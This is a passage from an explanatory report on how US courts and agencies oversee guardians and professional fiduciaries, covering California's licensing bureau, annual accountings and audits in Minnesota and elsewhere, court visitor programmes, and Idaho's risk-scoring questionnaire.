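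The alerts rely on Pennsylvania's records, so they miss charges in other states, such as Ohio or New Jersey, and thefts that nobody has reported. Unreported theft is the more serious problem, because a guardian who steals only from the person in her care may never appear in another court case.

### California's test of licensing

Licensing could fill part of that gap, because a licensing agency can collect complaints from all of a professional's clients. California created its Professional Fiduciaries Bureau about two decades ago, after the *Los Angeles Times* showed that judges were not preventing abuse. The bureau licenses and disciplines people who manage money for others as conservators, trustees or attorneys-in-fact. To renew their licences, they must complete continuing education every year, including two hours on ethics or cultural competency.

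CalMatters' April 2026 investigation, *‘A false front’*, found that the bureau had one employee for nearly 900 licensees, with some support from its parent department. The bureau received 174 complaints in 2025. It took 58 days on average to issue a citation, which it uses for matters such as late paperwork, but more than two years to suspend or revoke a licence or obtain its surrender. It had revoked five licences since 2022.

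Donna Bogdanovich managed a trust for a man named Vinyasi. Complaints about her began within months of her getting a licence. In about 2018 someone told the bureau that she was moving money between clients' accounts, and the bureau closed the complaint because it had no contact details for the alleged victim. Vinyasi complained in 2019 that she was not paying his rent, and he later became homeless. The scheme was exposed only after a victim went to the police in 2022. She pleaded no contest to taking more than $1.1 million from Vinyasi and other clients.

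At the bureau's request, a court suspended her licence weeks after her arrest. The suspension did not remove her from any of her appointments, because a licence and an appointment are separate permissions. While she was in jail, the bureau's records still showed her managing 24 cases and $2.8 million.

The bureau also depends on licensees to report their own misconduct. Leyla Zabih resigned as an elderly woman's conservator under a settlement in which the family agreed not to report her to the bureau. The bureau's rules forbid licensees to make such agreements, but a judge approved this one. On her next annual statement, Zabih answered "no" when asked whether she had resigned or settled in a case involving a complaint. A 2021 law would require courts to tell the bureau when they punish a licensee, but lawmakers have not funded it, so it has not taken effect.

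When CalMatters (2026) asked the bureau about a fiduciary who had directed $2.7 million of a client's money to her husband's companies, a spokesperson said that the bureau leaves it to judges to monitor such arrangements. California set up the bureau because judges were missing abuse, so relying on them largely defeats its purpose. Families cannot easily check on fiduciaries themselves, because since 2023 state law has barred the bureau from telling the public whether a court found that a licensee breached her duties.

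A more recent case may show the same weakness. In June 2026 the California Attorney General accused Gregory Oveross and his accountant of stealing more than $6 million from five clients between 2018 and 2025 (*Attorney General Bonta Announces the Arrest of Los Angeles Area Licensed Fiduciary*, 2026). Both men have pleaded not guilty, according to CalMatters' *The state says he stole millions from California seniors*. CalMatters found that the bureau renewed Oveross's licence every year, even though he left a question about settled complaints blank two years in a row. The bureau passed complaints about him to the state's justice department, but his licence remained valid for two more years, until just after his arrest.

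CalMatters looked for failures, so we cannot use its cases to estimate how often licensed fiduciaries steal or how many dishonest people the licence requirement deterred from applying. But the staffing, the delays and the missing reports from courts affect every licensee. A California licence shows that someone once met the entry requirements, but it is much weaker evidence of how they have acted since.

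Oversight may be improving. The governor appointed a new chief in July 2026, after the post had been vacant for almost two years. In August, the bureau brought formal accusations against three licensees and issued Zabih another citation (Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, 2026). It is too early to know whether the new chief will shorten the delays, and she cannot fund the 2021 law herself.

### What the principal knows

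A power of attorney usually involves no record check, bond or blocked account. The main screen is what the principal knows about the person he chooses.

Walter's knowledge of Carol can be better than any court's. When he signs the power of attorney at 72, he has known her all her life. He knows whether she repaid the money he lent her for a car, how she treated her grandmother, and whether she tells him when she has made a mistake. None of this appears in a database, and a judge who meets Carol for twenty minutes at a hearing will not learn it. His knowledge is most valuable when he has seen her handle money over many years and chooses her freely while he is well.

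Walter's own knowledge of Carol is less reliable than a background check for things people hide from their families. He may not know that she has gambling debts or is behind on her mortgage, and he may not want to know. He could find out by asking her for a credit report before he signs, but few parents would. His knowledge also goes out of date. If Carol's business fails when he is 79 and already confused, he may be unable to reconsider his choice. An alert system like Pennsylvania's would not help him, because it searches for guardians and Carol is not one.

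The principal's judgment is least reliable when he signs after his mind has begun to fail, or when he barely knows the person he is appointing. Both happened to Betty Stagnaro, a 93-year-old Californian with dementia. In 2022 Iris Hecker, a professional fiduciary, approached her in a nursing home and had her sign documents that gave Hecker control of her money and replaced the friend she had chosen to make her medical decisions. The bureau's investigators found that nobody had assessed whether Stagnaro was fit to sign, and that the independent witness required by state law was absent. Within three months Hecker had sold Stagnaro's condo. She also paid herself $65,000 in advance fees. Hecker later admitted to the bureau that her advance withdrawals were excessive, but told CalMatters that "there was no impropriety".

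## Preparing and checking the annual accounting

Background checks, bonds and blocked accounts can limit what a guardian takes, but they don't show a judge where the money went. Courts rely on the guardian's own reports for that. Hurme and Robinson quote a study of New York guardianships that calls such reports "the primary way in which the court learns of problems". A dishonest guardian can falsify them, so their value depends on what the court checks them against.

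### The inventory, the plan and the accounting

The inventory lists the person's assets and their values, along with income, debts and legal claims. Every state requires one from a guardian who manages property, typically within 30 to 90 days of the appointment. The 2017 uniform act allows 60 days, as do the National Probate Court Standards, a set of recommendations from the National College of Probate Judges. The standards also recommend an appraisal. Every later account starts from the inventory, so an omission in it carries forward.

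The financial plan sets out how the guardian intends to use the money. Under the uniform act, Carol would estimate her fees and how long the arrangement will last, and explain how she will involve Walter in decisions and help him regain the ability to manage his own money. A useful plan also includes a budget that a reviewer can compare with Carol's actual spending. In the 2020 survey that Hurme and Robinson report, 29 percent of respondents said their court consistently required a financial plan, and about 41 percent said it rarely or never did. The Standards suggest amending the plan after any significant change, such as a move to a nursing home.

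The annual accounting covers the previous year. In *Detecting Exploitation by Conservators* (2018), the National Center for State Courts counted 39 states whose statutes require one every year unless the court directs otherwise. Four states require one every two years, and others leave the timing to the court. Some ask for the first accounting early to check whether the guardian is preparing it correctly.

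Each accounting rests on one equation:

opening assets + receipts and gains − spending and losses = closing assets

Receipts are money coming in, such as a pension. Gains and losses are changes in the value of what the person already owns. Moving money between the person's accounts is neither a receipt nor spending, though beginners often enter it as both.

### A year of Walter's money

Suppose Carol's inventory lists $20,000 in a current account, $130,000 in savings certificates and $50,000 in a stock fund. Walter still lives at home, and the table omits his house because its value stays the same all year. Carol cashes a $25,000 certificate early to help pay for his care, and the bank keeps $500 as a penalty.

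| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Opening assets, from the inventory** | **$200,000** |
| Pension | + $19,000 |
| Interest | + $5,000 |
| Rise in the stock fund | + $2,000 |
| Home care | − $26,000 |
| Food and household goods | − $7,200 |
| Utilities, insurance and property tax | − $6,000 |
| House repairs | − $3,500 |
| Medical costs | − $2,500 |
| Surety bond premium | − $1,120 |
| Legal and court fees | − $1,080 |
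| Gifts to his church | − $600 |
| Penalty on the certificate | − $500 |
| **Closing assets** | **$177,500** |

The year-end statements show $20,500 in the current account, $105,000 in certificates and $52,000 in the fund. These also add up to $177,500, so the account balances. The judge can also see that Walter's savings fell by $22,500. At that rate they will last a little under eight more years, or much less if he needs a nursing home.

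### Three thefts in an account that balances

Now suppose that every figure in the table stays the same, but Carol has stolen $23,000.

Walter had another $15,000 at a credit union where his late wife used to bank. Carol left it out of the inventory and moved it to her own account. The $3,500 for house repairs went to her husband's building firm, for work worth $1,500. Only $20,000 of the home care money went to a care agency. Carol withdrew the other $6,000 in cash, $500 a month, and entered it as "care".

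The account still balances to the dollar because the cash and the inflated bill appear in it as spending, and the credit union money was never in the opening total. If Carol had pocketed the cash without recording it, her account would have shown $6,000 more than Walter's banks held. Checking the sums therefore exposes careless thieves and honest people who make arithmetic mistakes, but not someone who records each theft as a plausible expense.

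| Theft | Do the sums expose it? | Do bank statements expose it? | Does the plan expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 account missing from the inventory | No | No, because Carol sends no statement for it | No, because the plan starts from the same inventory |
| $2,000 overcharge by her husband's firm | No | No, because the bank did pay out $3,500 | Only if the plan allowed less for repairs |
| $6,000 in cash entered as care | No | Partly, because they show cash and not payments to a carer | Only if the plan allowed about $20,000 for care |

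The bank statements don't show whether the cash was spent on care, and some families really do pay a neighbour in cash to sit with a parent. A signed receipt or a call to the neighbour would help. If Carol had intended to take the cash all along, she would have budgeted $26,000 for care in her plan, so the plan is useful mainly against a guardian who starts stealing after writing it.

None of these checks reveals the credit union account. To find it, the court needs information that Carol did not choose to supply. Walter's tax return may show interest from a bank that is missing from the inventory, or his brother may remember the account. The National Center for State Courts recommends showing inventories and accountings to family members where appropriate, partly for this reason. Checking the repair bill also takes local knowledge, since the reviewer has to find out who owns the firm and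 what the job should have cost.

### Warning signs

The National Probate Court Standards list signs that should make a court look harder, whether by sending someone to visit, appointing a lawyer, calling in the police or simply checking more often. According to Hurme and Robinson, they include:

- late, irregular or unpaid bills
- no record of income the person should be receiving, such as Social Security or rent
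- no application for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, when the person needs it
- utility charges for an empty home
- purchases the person cannot use, such as a car
- cheques made out to cash, or unauthorised withdrawals from cash machines
- a guardian who has started to live more expensively
- concerns about the quality of care
- complaints from the person, relatives, friends or neighbours

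A reviewer with this list and Walter's bank statements would probably question the cash withdrawals. The repair bill matches none of the signs on the list. Some of the signs, such as the guardian's new car or a neighbour's complaint, will never appear in an accounting.

The signs of exploitation also implicate many innocent people. The National Center for State Courts notes that courts have based their lists of these signs on anecdote, and that unpaid bills, cash withdrawals and large purchases often reflect poor accounting, not exploitation. A daughter with a job and children, for example, may pay her father's electricity bill late because she is busy.

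### Who reads the accounts

Courts mean different things when they say they review an account. The National Center for State Courts uses "review" for checking that the papers arrived on time, "examination" for looking quickly at whether they seem complete and reasonable, and "audit" for having a trained person reconcile them with bank statements and invoices. State laws generally do not distinguish among the three. Carol's account would pass a review and very likely an examination.

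In the 2020 survey, respondents most often said that accountings are checked by court staff whose main job is reviewing reports, followed by the judge who made the order. A judge can act immediately on what she finds but may have no training in accounting. New Mexico gives its judges a one-page checklist that helps them notice missing documents but not false ones.

Florida requires its elected county clerks, who are constitutionally independent of the courts, to audit inventories and accountings. At least half of the counties have dedicated staff for this. Six clerks' offices also pool their investigators to handle complaints about professional guardians across the state. Hurme and Robinson report that these investigators looked into 1,342 allegations between 2016 and 2020 and substantiated 144, which involved about $2.8 million.

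In New York, an appellate court appoints court examiners, and a clerk assigns them to cases by rotation. An examiner has 30 days to audit each report. The examiner reconciles it with bank statements and receipts, considers whether each payment was necessary and proper, and stays with the case until the final accounting. The person under guardianship pays for the audit under a fee schedule based on the size of the estate, but the county pays if the estate is below $5,000.

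In Virginia, financial accounts go to a commissioner of accounts, who is appointed by a circuit judge and runs a separate office. Commissioners inspect inventories, approve accounts and decide whether the bond is large enough. But a guardian's report on how the person is living goes to the local social services department, and the two offices share no data system. A commissioner who reads that Walter spent $26,000 on care would not routinely see the report describing that care.

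Unlike most reviewers, Nashville's auditor has a standing court order that gives him access to financial records at any institution, so he does not have to rely on the statements a guardian chooses to send. He reviews each of about 300 financial cases at least once a year. He could use the order to obtain the credit union's records on Walter, but only if he thought to ask that credit union.

All of these reviewers examine a year that has already ended. In 2020 the probate court in Wayne County joined a pilot project to monitor accounts as transactions happen. The court orders guardians to enrol with a company that monitors their bank, investment and credit card accounts, and the court receives an alert when a transaction matches a warning sign it has chosen. An alert could reveal Carol's first $500 withdrawal before she made the other eleven. The court would still not see transactions in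 an account she never enrolled. Hurme and Robinson had no results from the pilot when they wrote in 2022.

### Minnesota's central auditors

Minnesota has the best-documented system. Until 2011 its counties checked accounts in their own ways. Some verified receipts, while others only added up the figures, according to Boyko, the manager of the state's audit programme, in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*. Hubert (2012), in *Protecting the Assets of Our Most Vulnerable in Minnesota*, examined past losses and found that they often involved late accounts and missing bonds. Counties also failed to warn one another. Ramsey County's audits found discrepancies in a professional guardian's accounts, and in 2006 the county sought her discharge, but she was still serving in Rice County in 2010. Prosecutors later charged her over the loss of nearly $69,000 belonging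 to ten people.

Ramsey County developed an online accounting system in 2005, and the state made it compulsory for all guardians of property from January 2011. Guardians must enter every transaction, not just annual totals. The original software would not accept an account until the sums balanced, so court staff did not have to add up the figures themselves. Guardians who are uncomfortable with computers may have a bookkeeper enter the figures, and a helpline is available for questions. The state also learned from the system how much money its courts were responsible for. In 2015 guardians filed 5,575 accounts covering $909 million (Boyko, Holt and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring*).

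Software that checks sums would have accepted Carol's account, so in 2012 Minnesota began hiring auditors to work for all 87 counties. An auditor asks the guardian for bank statements, cancelled cheques, invoices, receipts and tax returns. The auditor reconciles these with the account, considers whether the spending suits the person's circumstances, and sends the judge a report with recommendations. An audit takes eight hours on average, but can take from one hour for a tidy account to more than 40 for a complicated one. By late 2016 the programme had ten auditors, three of them part-time.

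Minnesota's court auditors can't audit every account. At first they audited each guardian's first annual account, if it covered more than $3,000, and every fourth account after that. The Minnesota Judicial Branch now has them audit all first accounts, later accounts above $10,000 at regular intervals, and any account that a court refers. A separate unit reviews later accounts of $10,000 or less. Starting with the first account makes sense because it teaches the guardian early what records to keep. But a guardian who starts stealing in the second year may have a few years before the next full audit. Between full audits, central staff compare the account with financial statements, which would catch a false balance but perhaps not an inflated repair bill.

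### Bookkeeping faults and possible theft

Auditors give each account a level, and Boyko reported the results for January to October 2016:

| Level | What the auditor found | Share of audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No problems | 17% |
| 2 | Minor errors, such as expenses in the wrong category | 48% |
| 3 | Several accounting faults, such as missing income or a wrong balance, but no concern of loss | 23% |
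| 4 | Concern of loss, or loans, mixed funds or improper spending | 12% |

In 2017 the programme added a fifth level for guardians who do not supply documents.

Bookkeeping faults without concern about loss were about six times as common as level 4 findings. The size of the error does not decide the level, so an account can be wrong by thousands of dollars and stay at level 3 if the auditor can see that the money went to the person's care. The auditors also allow for the family relationship. A husband who mixes his wife's money with his own may get a level 3, while a nephew who did the same with his aunt's would get a level 4.

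Many guardians at level 3 don't understand the job or lack the skills for it. A Hennepin County judge told the Star Tribune that most problems come from misunderstandings, not intentional wrongdoing. Better training might therefore prevent more faulty accounts than harsher penalties would. But the Star Tribune later reported on an evaluation of Minnesota guardianship in which an evaluator told state senators that the courts offered guardians only an optional 23-minute video.

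The level 4 files include examples of all three of Carol's methods. Auditors have found investment accounts missing from inventories, unqualified relatives paid professional rates for repairs, and cash withdrawals with no record of who benefited. They have also found a pickup truck with expensive accessories, bought for a nursing home resident who had no driving licence, and charges from nail salons and women's clothing shops in the account of an elderly man with a brain injury. One guardian invented an invoice for a prepaid burial account that did not exist, which a reviewer who only matched each payment to an invoice would have accepted.

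By July 2015, auditors had raised such concerns in nearly 14 percent of the cases they audited, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Minnesota's conservator auditing program earns national award, recognition* (2015). But when Boyko and colleagues analysed 1,302 audits from the first 17 months of the state's current software, which overlap with that period, they found only about 8 percent at level 4. The share evidently depends on which audits are counted. Referrals raise it because court staff refer the accounts that already worry them.

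Even so, these figures are more informative than GAO's hand-picked cases, because the auditors examine every first account above the threshold. They suggest that about one audited account in ten gives a trained auditor reason to worry about a loss. This is not the rate of theft, because some of those guardians had an innocent explanation and some thieves may have passed the audit, as Carol could if she were careful.

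An audit can also recover money before any hearing. Some guardians repaid what they had taken soon after they received the letter announcing the audit.

### Why the automatic flags did not work

Minnesota's system included automatic warning flags, which could have let auditors spend their eight hours on the worrying accounts. The courts advertised the flags in 2015 as one of the system's most important features, but Boyko and colleagues report that the auditors did not find them valuable and stopped consulting them. The flags were based on expert opinion and anecdote, while the auditors preferred to look for patterns they had learned from experience, such as heavy shopping or frequent restaurant meals.

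The National Center for State Courts then tried to derive better flags from the data. Its researchers began with about 60 variables from the 1,302 audits and narrowed them to 12 that seemed to help predict a level 4 result. A neural network trained on half of the audits correctly identified 42 of the 53 level 4 cases in the other half. The researchers drew ten simpler indicators from a further analysis, which a court could program into its software. These included round-number transactions, the number of bank accounts, the guardian's fees, and spending on vehicles, clothing and dining out.

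Boyko told the Senate committee in 2016 that the ten indicators could identify level 4 accounts, but they failed when the researchers tried them on 680 new audits. Accounts with more faults tended to trigger more indicators, but level 3 accounts triggered the most on average, slightly more than level 4 accounts. The indicators were detecting untidy bookkeeping, which a thief may avoid. The researchers advised against programming the indicators into court software.

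Part of the trouble was that guardians typed in the figures themselves, and one might enter Social Security monthly while another entered a single annual total. The person's age was often missing. The researchers also had no data from earlier years, so they could only compare one person's spending with another's. They recommended comparing each account with the same person's previous ones. A case reported in the Star Tribune suggests why that might work better. A man's spending had risen 58 percent in one year, and auditors noticed charges at a beachwear shop. The court replaced his daughter as guardian and ordered her to repay $24,746, and she later received two years' probation for financial exploitation.

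### What Minnesota's judges did with the audits

Auditors can only make recommendations, and the state's complaint office cannot remove or discipline a guardian either, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Complaint Process*, so every serious case goes to a judge. *Conservator Exploitation in Minnesota* (Uekert, Pogach and colleagues, 2018), a companion to the National Center for State Courts' *Examples of Conservator Exploitation*, tracked what happened next in 139 level 4 cases from audits between June 2012 and November 2015.

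The researchers counted a case as exploitation if prosecutors filed charges, a judge found a financial loss or ordered repayment, or the guardian paid money back. Only 31 cases qualified. In 28 of these, a judge took action after the audit, removing the guardian in 20 and requiring repayment in 18. Many judges did both. The researchers found one conviction under the state's financial exploitation law, of an employee whose own organisation had discovered the theft, which the audit only confirmed.

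The repayments came to $555,952, or about $31,000 a case, and 61 percent of the total had reached the victims' estates by the time the researchers collected their data. Most victims in the GAO's cases fared far worse. Insurers were responsible for about half the total, although a bond paid out in only five cases. Fewer than half of the 31 guardians had a bond, even though Minnesota law requires a bond or an alternative, such as a restricted account, when assets exceed $10,000.

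Relatives were the guardians in 24 of the 31 exploitation cases (77 percent), most often the victim's children. Relatives were also the guardians in 71 percent of all 139 cases, so this does not show that they are more dangerous than professionals.

The other 108 cases are harder to interpret. In 22, the person under guardianship died before or shortly after the hearing, and the court closed the file without deciding whether there had been a loss. In another 11, the person was still alive but the court never scheduled a hearing. In the remaining 75, the guardian may have given a good explanation, or the judge may have thought the evidence too weak. The researchers could not tell how many of these people had lost money.

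Some of the variation came from the judges. The National Center for State Courts interviewed six, who disagreed about their powers. Probate specialists read the statute as letting them do whatever was necessary to protect the money. Some judges with general caseloads thought that a lawyer or another outside party had to bring an action first. Under that reading, if an auditor reported Carol's cash withdrawals, the judge would not act until someone sued her. The judges also mentioned lack of time, the cost of lawyers and bitter family disputes. They said the exploitation had been obvious in the cases where they ordered repayment.

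### New Mexico's pilot audit

New Mexico audited guardians' reports without creating a new office. Under an agreement with the courts, the State Auditor, an executive branch official, examined annual reports from a sample of more than 300 guardianships. The auditors found 194 "risk factors", including missing documents, contradictory information, assets that guardians had understated or failed to account for, cheques that guardians had written to themselves, and large fees or reimbursements.

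The findings do not show that nearly two-thirds of the guardians had done something suspicious, because one bad report can contain several risk factors, and a missing receipt counts as one just as a missing asset does. The pilot did not sort its findings as Minnesota does, so they show that the reports needed attention but not how many people had lost money. The pilot's main contribution was probably to give courts trained auditors who did not work for them, while judges kept the final decision in each case. Boyko and colleagues report that the State Auditor then received money for three full-time staff to continue the work.

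### Sanctions, and who would replace Carol

Courts usually respond to a late accounting with a reminder. If that fails, the judge can order the guardian to appear in court and explain the delay, and can hold her in contempt if she does not. Minnesota's procedure starts with a notice to file or appear and can end with an arrest warrant.

Hurme and Robinson show that the penalties vary a good deal among states. New Mexico can charge $25 a day, so an accounting that is 30 days late could cost Carol $750. Texas allows a fine of up to $1,000 if she has no good reason, and Utah allows up to $5,000 if she wilfully withholds the report. A Georgia guardian can lose her pay, though this would not affect a daughter who serves unpaid. Kentucky courts can demand a larger bond, and Delaware courts can imprison a guardian for contempt. As a last resort, a court can remove the guardian and appoint someone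 else.

If an account is false or unexplained, the judge can order a corrected one, demand supporting documents, require court permission for certain transactions, make the guardian repay the money, or refer the case to a prosecutor. Honest mistakes usually need only a correction and some advice, such as opening a separate bank account for the guardianship. If the guardian hid an asset, the judge has much less reason to trust them with the rest.

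Courts tend to be lenient with guardians who file late. In the 2020 survey, 56 percent of respondents said the court holds a hearing when a guardian is habitually late, 28 percent said it replaces the guardian, and only 5 percent said it cuts the guardian's pay. One respondent said the court kept accepting late reports because guardians were "hard to replace" without affordable alternatives.

Judges' reluctance to remove guardians is often reasonable. Suppose Carol's accounting is four months late and full of errors, but the bank statements show that Walter's money was spent on his care. If the judge removes her and no other relative will serve, Walter will need a paid professional. If no professional will take so small an estate, he may have nobody to pay his carers. But if a judge never removes anyone, guardians learn that they can ignore deadlines, and those who do may be hiding something.

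Michael Long, a tribal court judge in Michigan, treats a missing report as a possible warning sign, although he finds that most people who fail to report do not know the court's rules. He may reconsider the bond or temporarily appoint an experienced co-guardian to work alongside the relative, instead of punishing the person who failed to report. With a co-guardian, Carol would keep looking after her father, and someone who knows how to prepare an accounting would see the bank statements every month.

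## Sending court visitors to see the person

A bank statement can show that Carol paid a care agency $20,000, but not whether anyone from the agency came to the house. Somebody has to go there to find out, and many courts can send a visitor, whom some states call an investigator.

A visitor to Walter's house could see whether there is food in the fridge, whether the heating works, and whether Walter is clean or has lost weight. The visitor could also check some of Carol's figures. If Walter, his brother and the agency's staff can't name anyone else who looks after him, the $500 a month in cash for "care" needs an explanation. The visitor could confirm that the house repair was done, although it might take a builder to see that a $3,500 job was worth only $1,500.

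A visitor can also ask whether Walter still needs a guardian, which an annual accounting doesn't cover. Dementia rarely improves, but someone who lost capacity after a stroke or a severe infection may recover. A guardian who charges fees has little reason to tell the court when that happens.

### From the judge's order to the judge's response

A visit begins with a court order, because doctors and banks won't otherwise share their records. Utah's standard order, which appears in the Utah Judiciary's *Attorneys in Guardianship Cases Training Series Part 4*, lets the visitor interview Walter, Carol, his doctors and anyone else concerned with his welfare. It also gives the visitor access to health, financial and tax records. Anyone who obstructs the visitor risks a fine or jail for contempt. The tax records may be as useful as the visit itself, since they could lead the visitor to Walter's missing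 credit union account.

The investigator then visits the house. Under the California Probate Code, as published by FindLaw, the investigator may not warn the conservator beforehand unless a judge orders notice because it is necessary or to protect the person from harm. With a week's notice, Carol could clean the house, fill the fridge and coach her father.

The California investigator must tell Walter in person that he is under a conservatorship and who his conservator is. He may have forgotten, or nobody may have explained it to him. The investigator then finds out whether he wants to end the conservatorship or change the conservator, and whether something less restrictive would now be enough. Where practicable, the investigator should also go through the accounting with Walter if he can follow it. Carol must hand over her books and receipts on request.

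The visitor should speak to Walter alone, because he depends on Carol and may not criticise her while she is in the room. This became harder in 2020, when Utah moved its visits online during the pandemic. A visitor raised concerns about privacy and undue influence, according to the Utah Judiciary's *WINGS History* (2022), and the courts added confidentiality rules and limits on recording to the order. Those rules can't stop a guardian from staying in the room, out of the camera's view.

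Walter's account may be wrong. An hour after lunch, a man with dementia may complain that nobody feeds him, so the visitor also needs to talk to his carers. In Nashville, reviewers request medical records from doctors and carers, then interview the conservator, the person and the carers, and inspect the home. Carers see Walter every day, but if Carol pays them, they may be reluctant to accuse her.

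The visitor then writes a report. A California investigator must deliver it at least 15 days before the court's review, with copies to Walter, Carol and their lawyers. Walter's closest relatives also receive a copy, without the confidential medical information, unless the judge decides that sending it would harm him. If Carol is his only child, the relatives' copy goes to her, not to Walter's brother. In Utah, the visitor's role ends with the report. Visitors can't file motions or join mediation, so someone else has to act on their findings.

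Since November 2020, Utah judges have had 60 days to review each report and make findings. That deadline is useful for a disputed expense but far too long if Walter isn't eating. In that case, the visitor should call adult protective services at once. In California, an investigator who suspects a problem can ask the judge to appoint a lawyer for the person, which may lead to the conservator's removal. Nashville's Office of Conservatorship Management (2026), which also employs the financial auditor, can itself bring a case to remove a conservator. That power would help when a judge believes, as one in Minnesota did, that he can't respond to an audit until an outside party brings an action.

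### Who visits, and who pays

Hurme and Robinson describe several ways of staffing these visits. The table compares five of them.

| Place | Who visits | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Paid court investigators | On a regular schedule | The person's estate, unless this would cause hardship |
| Utah | Trained volunteers, mostly retired professionals | When a judge orders a visit | The state pays the staff who run the programme |
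| Tarrant County, Texas (Probate Court Number Two) | Social work students | To inform the judge's yearly decision on the guardianship | The court pays a supervising social worker, and students earn course credit |
| Washington, DC | Students taking a master's degree in social work | When the court appoints them | The students volunteer their time |
| Alaska | 20 to 25 contractors | Every three years, or sooner if a judge orders it | A state agency |

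California's written rules are the most demanding. Hurme and Robinson describe reviews six months after the appointment, again six months later, and then every year. But the Tulare County Superior Court's *Probate Conservatorship Investigations* describes a visit after one year and then only every other year. Funding rules may explain some of the difference, because courts do not have to carry out certain duties that lawmakers added in 2006 until the legislature pays for them.

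California's investigators have also had far too many cases. An undated account by the Spectrum Institute, an advocacy group, cites a judge who told legislators that 20 investigators had 9,200 cases to examine each year. They had time for fieldwork only one day a week, so each would have had to conduct about nine interviews that day.

Volunteers are cheaper, but someone must recruit them, train them and check their reports. Utah started its programme in 2011 with a $270,000 grant, which ended in 2014. Between then and 2018, the programme depended for several years on one-off payments of about $160,000 from the courts. Three requests for permanent funding failed before the legislature agreed in 2018 to pay for two full-time staff. It added a third in 2022. The volunteers can be very good. Utah's include retired accountants, social workers and judges, and a retired accountant may notice things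 in Carol's records that a social worker would miss.

A social work student, by contrast, should be good at spotting an unmet need, such as a hearing aid that no longer works, but is less likely to question an invoice. Students also graduate, so Walter might meet someone new at each visit. Tarrant County's other probate court uses lay volunteers instead.

In Alaska, a court visitor reviews each guardianship every three years. The visitor reads the annual reports, interviews the person and those who provide services, and recommends whether the guardianship should continue. But three years is a long time between reviews for a man of 81 with dementia. Alaska also has trouble recruiting visitors in small towns, where the visitor may be a friend of the guardian.

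If Carol controls only her father's money, some of these programmes might never send Walter a visitor, even though her control of the money determines whether he can pay for care. Nashville's home visits are for people whose conservator makes personal decisions, such as where they live. Utah's visitors also work mainly on guardianships of that kind, although judges can send them in cases that concern only money.

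### How long Walter would wait

In late 2020, Nashville could review the welfare of 50 people each quarter, out of about 2,400 cases. At that rate of 200 visits a year, each person would be visited once every 12 years on average.

Because the office picked these cases at random, some people would wait much longer. If it drew from the full list every time, Walter would have about a 65 percent chance of going five years without a visit. The actual pace seems to have been even slower. In *Conservatorship Management*, the office's director, Bryant (2021), reported about 700 home visits roughly seven years after the office opened. At roughly 100 a year, the average wait would be 24 years.

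In 2023, Nashville added its own welfare review unit to work alongside the city's social workers. The office's caseload has also grown, to 3,221 conservatorships and guardianships, including guardianships of children. At 200 visits a year, covering them all would take about 16 years.

In Utah, judges appointed visitors in 215 of about 24,000 active cases in 2020, or 0.9 percent. Forty percent of those assignments, about 86, were to find guardians who had fallen behind on their reports. Only a quarter, about 54, were to investigate the person's circumstances or check on their wellbeing, or about one for every 440 active cases. Some of the remaining assignments may also have involved seeing the person. The pandemic may have reduced appointments in 2020, but even five times as many would have covered less than 5 percent of cases. The program still relies on "dozens" of volunteers, according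 to the Utah Judiciary's *Court Visitor Program*.

Idaho has a monitoring coordinator in each of its seven judicial districts, in positions the legislature funded in 2016. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Guardianship & Conservatorship* reports 10,229 open cases statewide, including those of children. That is about 1,460 per coordinator. A coordinator who made one home visit every working day would need nearly six years to see everyone. Coordinators also review the annual reports, which leaves less time for visits.

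Hillsborough County in Florida aims to visit every person under guardianship at least once a year, using staff and student interns. This goal is unusual, since only 13 percent of respondents to the 2020 national survey said that court staff visit regularly.

### Choosing whom to visit first

A court that can visit only a few people has to choose them somehow. Idaho uses a questionnaire that scores each guardianship. Thaemert and Bieri's *DCM Tool* (2016), a presentation by two members of the state supreme court's staff, includes the version for open adult cases. It awards points for facts about the guardian, the person and their surroundings:

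- 5 points if the guardian has ignored a request from the court
- 2 to 5 points if the guardian has failed to file annual reports, depending on how long this has gone on
- 3 to 5 points if the guardian controls who can see the person
- 4 points if nobody else, such as a relative or an employer, keeps an eye on the situation
- 5 points if the person cannot eat, wash or dress without help
- 5 points if the guardian depends on the person for somewhere to live

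A total below 14 means low monitoring, 14 to 17.9 means medium, and 18 or more means high. Thaemert and Bieri put 80 percent of cases in the low band, 15 percent in the medium band and 5 percent in the high band. Cases in the high band require an in-person visit, a yearly review of the guardian's report and a yearly search of court records.

The Idaho Supreme Court's *DCM Tool Instructions* add some safeguards. Most unknown answers still add points, and the score is invalid if more than a fifth of the answers are unknown. Staff can recommend moving a case up one level if the score seems too low, and in new cases the judge makes the final decision. The instructions also warn that the score is "not intended to be a true indicator of risk".

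To see why that warning matters, suppose Carol is responsible for Walter's care as well as his money and is stealing from him as before. Walter has fairly complex medical needs (2 points) and some difficulty saying what he wants (3 points), and Carol receives his federal benefits on his behalf (1 point). She files her reports on time, visits every week and has no criminal record. The case scores 6, which is in the low band.

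Suppose a woman needs help with everything (5 points), has very complex medical needs (4 points) and can hardly communicate (5 points). Her son is devoted to her but exhausted (4 points). Her case scores 18 and gets a visit. The visit is worthwhile because the son needs help and his mother couldn't complain if he stopped coping. But the score is a better guide to the need for care than to theft. On average, medical factors contribute more points than any other section, including the one about the guardian.

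The score can also steer visitors away from most of the harm, even if it works fairly well. If 10,000 cases were divided as in Idaho, with serious neglect in 10 percent of the high band and 1 percent of the low band, the high band would contain 50 neglected people among 500, and the low band 80 among 8,000. Visiting the high band first is still right, since a visitor there is ten times as likely to find neglect. But a court that never visits the low band will miss those 80 people without learning that they exist.

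Random visits avoid that problem because a guardian can't lower her chance of a visit by filing tidy reports. They also let the court estimate how common neglect is across all its cases. But most random visits find nothing wrong. In the same imaginary caseload, if 3 percent of people in the medium band were neglected, 200 random visits would find about four neglected people, while 200 visits to people in the high band would find 20.

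Nashville combines random selection with referrals from judges and credible informants. Utah lets anyone request a visitor, including the person under guardianship, but a judge must agree. Complaints can direct a visitor to a problem quickly, but they depend on someone noticing the problem and speaking up, which is also the main weakness of a power of attorney. If a person has no friends and the guardian turns visitors away, there may never be a complaint.

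A reasonable compromise would be to direct most visits to cases with high scores or credible complaints, and keep perhaps a fifth for cases chosen at random. The random visits would also test the score, because finding as much neglect in the low band as in the high one would show that Idaho's points were wrong. Thaemert and Bieri listed further validation as a next step in 2016. Minnesota's experience suggests this is worth doing, since its warning signs for accounts seemed promising until researchers tried them on new audits.

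### Do visits reduce harm?

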